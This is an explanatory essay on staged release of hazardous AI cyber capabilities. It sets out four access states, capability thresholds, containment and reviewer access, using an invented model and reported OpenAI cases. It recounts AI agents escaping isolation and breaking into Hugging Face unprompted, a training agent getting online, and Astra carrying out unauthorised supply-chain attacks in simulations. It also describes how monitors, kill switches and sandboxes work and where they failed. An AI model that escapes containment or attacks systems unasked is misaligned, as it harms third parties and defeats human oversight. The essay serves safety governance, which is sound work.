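# Moving a hazardous AI capability from research to limited deployment: states, evidence, records and audits

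## The four states and where staged release comes from

AI laboratories test new models for *hazardous capabilities*, which are abilities that could make it materially easier to cause severe harm, for example by developing cyberattacks or biological weapons. Many of these abilities also have good uses. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help an engineer repair a program or an intruder break into it, so a laboratory that discovers this ability has to decide who may use it, where and for what. In a staged release, the laboratory makes that decision in steps, widening access a little and reviewing what happened before widening it again.

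Real laboratories now face this decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Suppose that another laboratory finds a weaker form of this ability in a model called M1, which can search a large program for unknown flaws and write working attack code for some of them. M1 is invented, and all the numbers given for it are assumed.

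### Why "released or not released" is too coarse

GPT-6.1 Terra is an OpenAI model that operates desktop software. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra reaches the same level of cyber ability as Astra, but OpenAI has still opened it to all users on four ChatGPT plans and to outside developers. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra, and it gives copying invoices into accounting software as an example of a job for Terra. Calling Terra "released" is accurate, but it gives almost no idea of whether a stranger can get attack code out of the model.

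A model can also cause harm while it is held back from release. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of cyber ability, agents running with reduced safeguards got around the controls that isolated them and broke into systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

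Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert workshop at Oxford, that the harm expected from a system depends on its users' skills and the surrounding defences as well as on what the model can do. M1 has the same ability in a sealed laboratory as on a public website, but the consequences are very different.

Some scales of model release are finer than yes or no. In 2024, a US agency asked how it should treat models with openly available weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which anyone who has them can run). In response, the trade association SIIA (2024) cited a scale that runs from fully closed, through hosted access, access through a programming interface and access to fine-tuning, to unrestricted weights, data and code. AIPGWG (2024), a policy working group, also described a spectrum between fully open and fully closed. These scales measure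 how much of the model outsiders receive. Nearly everything that happens inside a laboratory falls on the first step, "fully closed", which the first three of the four states below divide further.

### The four states

A *state* is a written set of permissions for who may use a capability, where and for what. The laboratory assigns a state to a capability in a particular *configuration*, which is one model version with its safeguards, tools and access settings. M1 with a classifier (a second model that blocks requests for attack code) and M1 without it are different configurations, so the laboratory may assign the capability a different state in each at the same time. A *transition* is a recorded decision that moves a capability from one state to another, in either direction.

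| State | Who may use the capability | Where | What they may do with its outputs | Harm newly possible compared with the state before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-only | Named researchers | An isolated environment | Study them, and nothing else | (First state) The model escapes its isolation, or a thief takes its weights |
| Review-only | The researchers, plus appointed reviewers from inside or outside the laboratory | An isolated environment that the laboratory controls | Judge the capability and its safeguards; no practical work | A reviewer, or someone who steals a reviewer's access, carries off attack code or a method |
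| Local-only | The laboratory's own staff | The laboratory's own systems | Practical work within those systems, such as repairing the laboratory's code | An employee misuses the capability, or the model damages live systems or reaches outsiders through them |
| Bounded deployment | Outsiders who accept written limits | Services that the laboratory can monitor and cut off | The work that the limits allow | A customer, or a thief with a customer's account, attacks third parties |

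*General release* follows bounded deployment and makes the capability available to the public without vetting each user. A laboratory may decide never to take a given capability that far.

The names of the four states are working definitions, not an industry standard, and no published framework appears to use them as a series. There is little settled practice for them to contradict. Caputo and colleagues found that organisations had taken different and sometimes incompatible approaches to sorting AI risks, and called the whole field immature.

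Here, "local-only" means use inside the laboratory's own systems, which laboratories usually call internal deployment. Elsewhere, running a model locally often means running it on one's own machine, perhaps with no network connection. OpenAI (2024) used the word in roughly that sense when it praised open weights for letting people run models on their own devices. A laboratory's systems are usually widely connected, so the local-only state is riskier than its name suggests.

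### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 18, 2026, describes the closest published scheme, which has three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and monitors the model's behaviour closely. During external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

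OpenAI's research stage corresponds to research-only, and its internal deployment to local-only. The step between them is large. According to a Chinese news account, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, once a model is in internal deployment, OpenAI's staff may give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which increases the risk. External deployment covers both bounded deployment and general release, so a programme for a handful of vetted security firms and the opening of Terra to whole subscription plans would count as the same stage.

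This scheme has no separate review-only stage. OpenAI treats review as an event at the gate between two stages, and reviewers presumably work under the permissions of one or the other. Its newest outside reviews fit that reading. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may see, including model checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), source code and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments cover models "during training and internal use". So this part of the outside review runs alongside internal use, which can begin before the review is finished.

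There is a good argument for doing it that way. One claim Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and nobody can test that until internal use begins. A separate review state also takes time and exposes more people to dangerous outputs.

The reason for having one anyway is to protect reviewers' independence. If engineers have spent a month relying on M1 to repair their code, a reviewer who then finds a serious problem has to take a working tool away from colleagues, who will argue. A reviewer who reports before anyone depends on M1 can say no much more easily. With a named state, the laboratory must also write down whether reviewers may run the capability without its safeguards, on which machines, and what they may take away with them.

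Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved some way towards putting review first. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review process that precedes internal deployment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would go further. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he wants the law to require risk assessments before training or internal deployment of new frontier models, and to let regulators block internal use as well as commercial release. Both treat the start of internal use as something that needs approval, but neither amounts to a review-only state, since a review process can exist without its own written permissions.

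### From GPT-2 to capability thresholds

Staged release of language models goes back at least to 2019. OpenAI's GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time, and the company was unsure whether people would use it for things like phishing emails. By OpenAI's account, it released a small version first and larger ones over time, so that people could study the effects after each release. When it saw no significant misuse, it published the full weights. The stages differed in model size, but the audience was always the general public, and OpenAI could not have taken any version back.

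With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI changed its release method. It kept the weights and let developers send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI said this would help fund its research and let it respond to misuse and broaden access over time, whereas access to an open model "cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses turn up. From then on OpenAI adjusted the terms of access, and bounded deployment comes from that change.

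OpenAI later gave a government agency a supporting example. Together with Microsoft, it had detected and disrupted state-backed groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to assist cyber operations, and it argued that this would have been impossible if the groups had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI was defending its own business model, so its argument deserves some skepticism, but it is hard to dispute that a developer cannot monitor or cut off a copy it does not host.

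Both decisions were judgements about a single model, made when the model was ready. Companies later began to set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, traces the first company policy of this type to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of them. The dangers these policies most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

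OpenAI's version has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before deployment, and one at Critical also needs them during development, whatever the plans for release. According to Help Net Security, a model can reach Critical for cybersecurity in either of two ways. It can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems with no human involved, or it can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

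Even when a developer sets a threshold in advance, the safeguards required at that threshold can change. In March 2024 OpenAI told the US government that it would not deploy High or Critical systems, or even train Critical ones, unless its safeguards could bring the risk down to "Medium". The April 2025 version of its framework instead asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to judgement. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of November 30, 2026, proposes that progress past each successive threshold should depend on demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

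A threshold determines how strong the safeguards must be, but not who should get M1. The laboratory needs the states to decide whether M1 should go to its own engineers, to a few outside firms or to nobody.

### Why the order matters

Each state should produce the evidence that the next one needs. While M1 is research-only and contained, researchers learn how strong its flaw-finding is when they push it as hard as they can. Reviewers need that result to tell whether a safeguard blocked M1 or M1 failed at the task. The reviewers' own tests then show which safeguards hold, which the laboratory needs to know before it writes rules for its staff. Use by staff shows how M1 behaves over weeks of ordinary work and how often the monitoring misses something. Both findings help the laboratory set limits for an outside access programme. If the laboratory skips the middle states, customers will be the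 first to find the gaps in its safeguards and monitoring.

The evidence is incomplete at every step. Caputo and colleagues point out that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and they recommend that developers reassess risk repeatedly, from before training until after deployment. OpenAI has long held that it can learn only so much in a laboratory and has to learn the rest from real-world use. That is a fair argument for moving forward eventually, and for doing so in small steps, since a developer that expects to learn something unwelcome should want to be able to act on it.

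The laboratory's power to act shrinks as access widens. In the first three states it can close the accounts it controls, and most of the people using them are its employees or appointees. In bounded deployment it can still cut a customer off, but it cannot recall attack code the customer has already copied. Once the weights are public, it can no longer cut off access, and whoever holds the weights can often remove the safeguards too, as OpenAI noted in 2024. Publishing M1's weights would therefore amount to general release even under a restrictive licence, because the laboratory could not enforce the licence on copies it cannot see.

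Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with AI risk, cites Meta's LLaMA-1 and a model from the developer Mistral as examples. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) lists LLaMA among its examples of staged release, but a plan for stages does little once somebody has leaked a copy.

Even without leaks, rivals catch up. Hugging Face observed in the same response that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. MIRI estimated the lag at about two years, though it called the estimate naive. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at generally six to twelve months in late 2026. If others will soon have M1's ability anyway, holding M1 back only delays the spread of that ability.

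That is true, but the time can still be useful. In 2024, OpenAI compared the situation to responsible disclosure, the practice in which security researchers keep a flaw secret until the software's makers have had a chance to fix it. It suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to powerful models for the same reason. For M1, this would mean giving the people who maintain the vulnerable programs its findings, or supervised use of the model, before attackers have an equivalent.

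## Classifying a capability and holding it in research-only

A laboratory cannot usefully assign a state to "M1", because the name covers many configurations. For example, when OpenAI published Astra's scores at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), it noted that they came from a version with Daybreak Blue access, its setting for defensive security work, rather than the default version. Anyone who assumes the scores apply to every version of Astra will overestimate what an ordinary customer can get out of it.

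M1's configuration should also include how many copies may run at once. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) mentions that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a famous mathematical problem. That many copies of M1 searching one program would probably find flaws that a single copy misses.

A model's capabilities can be in different states. Suppose M1 can provide no more help with biology than a textbook. The laboratory could let its staff use M1 for biology while flaw-finding stays in research-only, but only if something reliably separates the two. A classifier that blocks requests for attack code might do this. But anyone who can run M1 without the classifier gets everything M1 can do, so the laboratory should protect the weights according to the most dangerous capability in them. It should assign different states only where a tested safeguard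 separates the capabilities. OpenAI planned Astra's release this way, with narrower access to its advanced cyber features than to the rest of the model.

### When a changed configuration keeps its state

Models change so often that a laboratory would never finish testing if it repeated every test after every change. But if it let each new version inherit the old version's state, it would eventually misjudge what a model could do.

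Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists changes that call for a new assessment. These include small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) or releasing its weights. If OpenAI has found that a model is below High, the lower of its two thresholds, fine-tuned or compressed versions ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think they have become much more capable. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

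Most of the events that trigger an assessment at OpenAI are kinds of deployment. For a model still in development, OpenAI chooses a version to assess if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. A laboratory that follows these rules can easily miss a research model. According to 日本時事新聞, the main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It is safer to classify a model as research-only as soon as it might plausibly have the capability, whatever the plans for it.

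The rules below adapt OpenAI's list to the four states.

| Change to M1's configuration | Effect on the state of its flaw-finding |
|---|---|
| The laboratory runs the same version, safeguards and tools on equally secure machines | The new copy inherits the state |
| The laboratory adds a safeguard or takes away a tool | The state stays the same; any advance needs a transition of its own |
| The laboratory trains M1 further, compresses it, or trains another model to imitate it | Research-only until short tests show no meaningful gain in ability and no loss of safeguards since the last full assessment |
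| M1 gains a tool, a network connection or many more parallel copies | The new configuration starts in research-only; the old one keeps its state |
| The laboratory removes a safeguard or discovers that one does not work | Research-only |
| The laboratory plans to let outsiders fine-tune M1 or to publish its weights | Research-only until researchers have tested versions that they fine-tuned themselves |

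The short tests should compare each version with the last one that researchers assessed in full, because small gains add up. Suppose that M1 exploits 10 of 50 test flaws and the laboratory ignores any gain of two or fewer over the previous version. After five rounds of training, M1 could exploit 20 without triggering a new assessment.

These rules will slow people down. An engineer who wants to connect M1 to a new debugging tool has to wait, even though the tool may make no difference. The laboratory can reduce the delay by testing a bundle of likely tools in advance, so that M1's state already covers them.

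### High and Critical

The laboratory also has to decide whether an ability is dangerous enough for any of this to apply. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, the harm would not be possible with existing tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three categories of ability currently qualify, and each has two thresholds.

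| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the production of a threat without human intervention when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or invents and carries out new attacks on such targets from a high-level goal |
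| AI self-improvement | The model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | The model fully automates AI research, or speeds up a generation of progress fivefold compared with 2024 for several months |

A model rated High in cybersecurity, M1's kind of ability, needs strong security controls while OpenAI is still developing it and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A High rating therefore affects the local-only state, well before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

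M1 finds unknown flaws and writes working attack code for some of them, so it would probably count as High, but the line between High and Critical is unclear. In an earlier post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High as including working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Critical differs from this mainly in how many systems the model can break, how wide a range of flaws it can use and how much human help it needs. A laboratory should set numerical thresholds for all three before it tests M1, or the people who want to use M1 will argue for whichever interpretation suits them.

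To classify a capability, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The tests use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available supporting software. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper research, such as expert testing. If a model may be hiding its ability, OpenAI's options include assuming the upper end of what it could do. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, starts with low-cost tests and has "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as thresholds for hazardous capabilities.

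OpenAI's definitions may soon change. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) said the company was still working on a framework for its newer training practices. No successor to version 2 appears to have come out by the start of December. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU's AI Act, but OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

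The delay matters because version 2 was unfinished for Critical capabilities, the highest level. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the 2025 version pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to them. OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level, but Astra apparently reached it before the update.

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, but a laboratory cannot assume that a model at the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework would cross a particular threshold in Anthropic's. M1's record should include which policy the laboratory used, and which version.

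### How OpenAI classified Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the decision to the previous night, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessment. Without waiting for proof, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

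OpenAI reported that, eleven days later, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secured environments first. This was sensible, because stopping safety research during a pause delays the evidence needed to end the pause.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had placed at High. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found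 unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

The expert assessment is much better evidence than the perfect score. The Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, so a model could get a perfect score on a test of known ones and still not meet it. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI said it based its conclusion on the whole investigation, which its framework allows. Outsiders can see that Astra is very capable, but they cannot easily check exactly where OpenAI set the cutoff.

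They also cannot check whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development. OpenAI let some work continue under stricter controls, and on August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it confirmed the classification. These decisions were consistent with the framework if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, but OpenAI has described those requirements only in outline.

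### False alarms and late ones

Treating Astra as Critical before the evidence was complete took OpenAI time and money. The company delayed research, rebuilt parts of its infrastructure and added monitoring, which it estimated at about a fifth of the computing power being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relayed the company's warning that the safeguards may also affect customers by mistaking legitimate activity for misuse and slowing or stopping it, including work unrelated to security. If Astra had turned out to be below Critical, some of this would have been unnecessary.

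The July incident shows the danger of the opposite mistake, underestimating a capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring might well have helped. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than a live incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened, but an alert that early would have left a lot of time to respond.

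A little arithmetic helps to compare the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that M1 has reached the higher level, *F* the cost of restricting it needlessly, and *L* the cost of failing to restrict it when it is that dangerous. On average, restricting M1 is cheaper when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

If a false alarm would cost $10 million and a late alarm $490 million, the laboratory should restrict M1 when it sees more than a 2% chance that M1 has reached the higher level. If $450 million of the $490 million would fall on outsiders and the laboratory counts only its own $40 million, its cut-off rises to 20%. Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, but a laboratory that leaves out harm to outsiders will consistently act too late.

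Treating every model as Critical would cause false alarms, which also hurt people outside the laboratory because defenders wait longer for a tool that could help them. If false alarms were frequent, staff would probably start to treat the label as a formality. OpenAI has taken a middle course, planning and testing as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. A default like that works best when it is easy to reverse. For M1, the laboratory could impose the stricter controls at once and set a date, perhaps three weeks away, by which researchers must either confirm the higher level or explain why the evidence now rules it out. If they can do neither, the controls should stay.

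### The conditions of research-only

In research-only, the laboratory keeps a list of named people who may run M1, each with a stated purpose. Working at the company does not by itself qualify someone for the list. People who can run M1 should not be able to copy its weights, which the laboratory encrypts and stores under separate permissions. The machines are isolated from the company's other systems and have no live internet connection. The laboratory monitors every run, and somebody on duty has the authority to stop one.

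These conditions are stricter than those for a product, even though so few people can use the model. 日本時事新聞 summarises OpenAI's reasons. Models in research may not have finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes use much larger setups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents. During training, a model also takes huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

M1's outputs stay inside too, with one exception. If M1 finds a serious flaw in software that the public uses, keeping it secret leaves those users exposed. OpenAI began reporting the two new flaws found during Astra's benchmark test to the software's maintainers. The rules for M1 should let a named person report such flaws too, giving maintainers the details they need to repair the software and withholding any attack code they don't need.

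Containment failed in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that allegation.

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume. In the following weeks, it required stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It redesigned its network controls so that compromising a single job or service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and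 cut back permissions that had been permanently switched on.

In October OpenAI went further and took frontier training offline, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that models that need to practise using the web now get an "offline world" of stored pages. For M1, the equivalent would be copies of real programs on sealed machines, where it could look for flaws without being able to touch anybody's live system.

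OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, including the few outside connections it had kept after July for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the attacking agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services". OpenAI patched the problems and tightened the network further. A machine with even one harmless-looking connection is not isolated, so a laboratory holding M1 should test each such connection as hard as the main barrier.

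OpenAI says it will keep training offline until better safeguards justify broader access, but Engadget notes that it has not said what those improvements would be. M1's record should specify what would end its restriction, because people tend to leave open-ended restrictions in place indefinitely or drop them when they are in a hurry.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the newest addition, a central switch called Control Room, which gives each research job an identity number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds of an order to stop the job. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests. OpenAI put the switch in the software that runs the models because researchers' own code varies too much and changes too often to be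 relied on for a critical protection.

Every research job that uses a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Approval may provide less assurance than the term suggests. In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

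Neither Control Room nor the offline world has much of a public record yet. In September the isolation failed again, in a smaller lapse, when a training agent got online. Monitoring caught it within minutes, which is an encouraging sign for the monitoring. The lapse led OpenAI to halt its most advanced training until October.

### Before reviewers come in

Moving M1 to review-only gives more people access to it, some of whom may work for other organisations. OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors give an idea of what to settle before the move. OpenAI lists protocols for the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

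Publication is the hardest of these to agree on. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information but may not object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

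Before the laboratory admits M1's reviewers, it should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

- Has the laboratory written down the exact configuration, including the number of copies that may run at once, and agreed not to change it during the review?
- Have researchers tested M1 at full strength, without refusals and with good tools, and recorded how unsure they are of the result?
- Does the record name the threshold, the policy and its version, and explain why M1 falls where it does?
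- Has somebody tried hard to break the containment, using a model at least as capable as M1?
- Have the people on duty stopped a live run, and checked what happens when the stopping system is down?
- Does each reviewer have a name on the list, a declared set of interests, and a secure place to work that the laboratory controls?
- Do the reviewers know which versions, records and staff they may consult, and what they may take away?
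- Have both sides agreed in writing who settles disputes, what the laboratory may remove from a report, and whether the reviewers may tell readers that something is missing?

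## Review-only: what reviewers test before anyone may use the capability

Once the laboratory has settled the terms of the review, it can let the reviewers run M1. They run it only to judge it, before staff may use it for work. The reviewers have no stake in the project, whereas many of the researchers, who know M1 better than anyone, helped build it and would like it to succeed.

OpenAI came close to this arrangement with Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that could block internal use, and a period of restricted use before Astra became more widely available to staff as a coding agent. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, has a lighter version, in which the developer runs short tests before giving new teams access to a model or using it for significant internal operations.

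### Who reviews, and with what access

An internal team can start at once. Its members know which of the laboratory's systems M1 would interact with, and the laboratory can show them training data and source code that it would hesitate to give outsiders. The team should report to someone whose targets do not depend on M1. Even then, the reviewers have the same employer, and probably the same launch date, as the people whose work they are judging.

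Contracted evaluators run tests that the laboratory did not write and has not trained its models on. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes tests in which the model attacked current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. On easy, medium and hard challenges, Astra did much better than the comparison model, but it solved none of the "Elite" ones. Contracted evaluators depend on the laboratory for access, however, and may not get much. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them.

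Government institutes know things about real attackers that companies do not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators could use this knowledge to judge national security risks. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have voluntary agreements with OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case that supports giving such reviewers time. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and its testers at first thought that OpenAI's protections made both useless to an attacker. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

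Evaluators who are embedded in a company to check its process have a different job, which belongs to auditing.

All three kinds of reviewer need a version of M1 with its safeguards switched off, because refusals can hide an ability. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra refused many of the questions and scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Without refusals, Astra would probably score somewhere in between, so a reviewer who has only the refusing version cannot tell whether it would reach the warning level.

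Reviewers also need to read the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. AISI normally receives summaries of Astra's reasoning, but in long simulated cyber exercises up to 80% of them were missing. Finally, reviewers need access to the version that staff would use, with its safeguards on, since that is the configuration the laboratory wants to move. Testing how well those safeguards resist a determined attacker is a larger job and can wait until the laboratory considers outside use.

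### Early access for the US government

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give government reviewers early access to their models. A developer may submit a model, and if the model is strong enough at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days. The National Security Agency will set the threshold using a classified benchmark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

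Press accounts differ on which release the 30 days precede. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI says the government vets models before their public release. A Reuters story on TechCentral says the vetting comes before release to trusted partners, which is much earlier. Mondaq's legal analysis, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, supports Reuters, describing section 3 of the order as providing for access "before releasing it to other trusted partners". If the Associated Press were right, a laboratory could give M1 to fifty security firms before any government tester had seen it.

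On either reading, internal use may already have begun when the 30 days start. A laboratory could let its staff work with M1 for months and still participate fully in the government's scheme. Government access under the order therefore cannot replace a review-only state, although a laboratory can invite the same testers earlier.

The 30 days are also a maximum, cut from 90 in an earlier draft. The government gets no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Under a clause quoted by CNN, nothing in the voluntary scheme authorises mandatory licensing (Gold, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, 2026). OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 2026).

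In practice, relations between the government and the laboratories have been only loosely "voluntary". Later that June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive testing "is not a bad idea" but he disliked the government picking the customers. That same month, Anthropic switched off two of its models for all users because of an export-control order.

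Altman's distinction is useful because the executive order lets the government help choose the trusted partners but, as Mondaq notes, contains no criteria for the choice. A laboratory that invites government testers to examine M1 should record their findings about the model separately from any advice about who should get it.

### What M1 can do, and what it does unasked

Reviewers have to judge both M1's capability (what it can do when somebody wants it to attack) and its propensity (what it tends to do when nobody has asked for an attack). OpenAI made a similar distinction for Astra between malicious people using the model and the model acting without authorisation. Stopping every malicious user wouldn't necessarily stop a model from breaking into systems on its own.

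Reviewers measure capability by pushing the model as hard as they can. AISI's newest test, published in December 2026, is a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI gave each model a goal but no instructions for reaching it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

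The result does not mean that either model could take over any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, the network was small, and no security team was watching or responding. But AISI thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

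A propensity test needs different conditions. Reviewers give the model ordinary instructions and see whether it stays within them. They should leave its refusal training in place, because a version trained to comply with everything may behave differently in other ways too. They should usually switch off separate classifiers, because these would block a bad action and hide the model's attempt.

The two kinds of test also need very different numbers of runs. One success is enough to show that M1 can do something, but a propensity is a rate, and reviewers may need thousands of runs to estimate a low rate.

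### AISI's simulations of Astra

Before Astra's release in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets it hadn't been told to attack. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to each of Astra's commands, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

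Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

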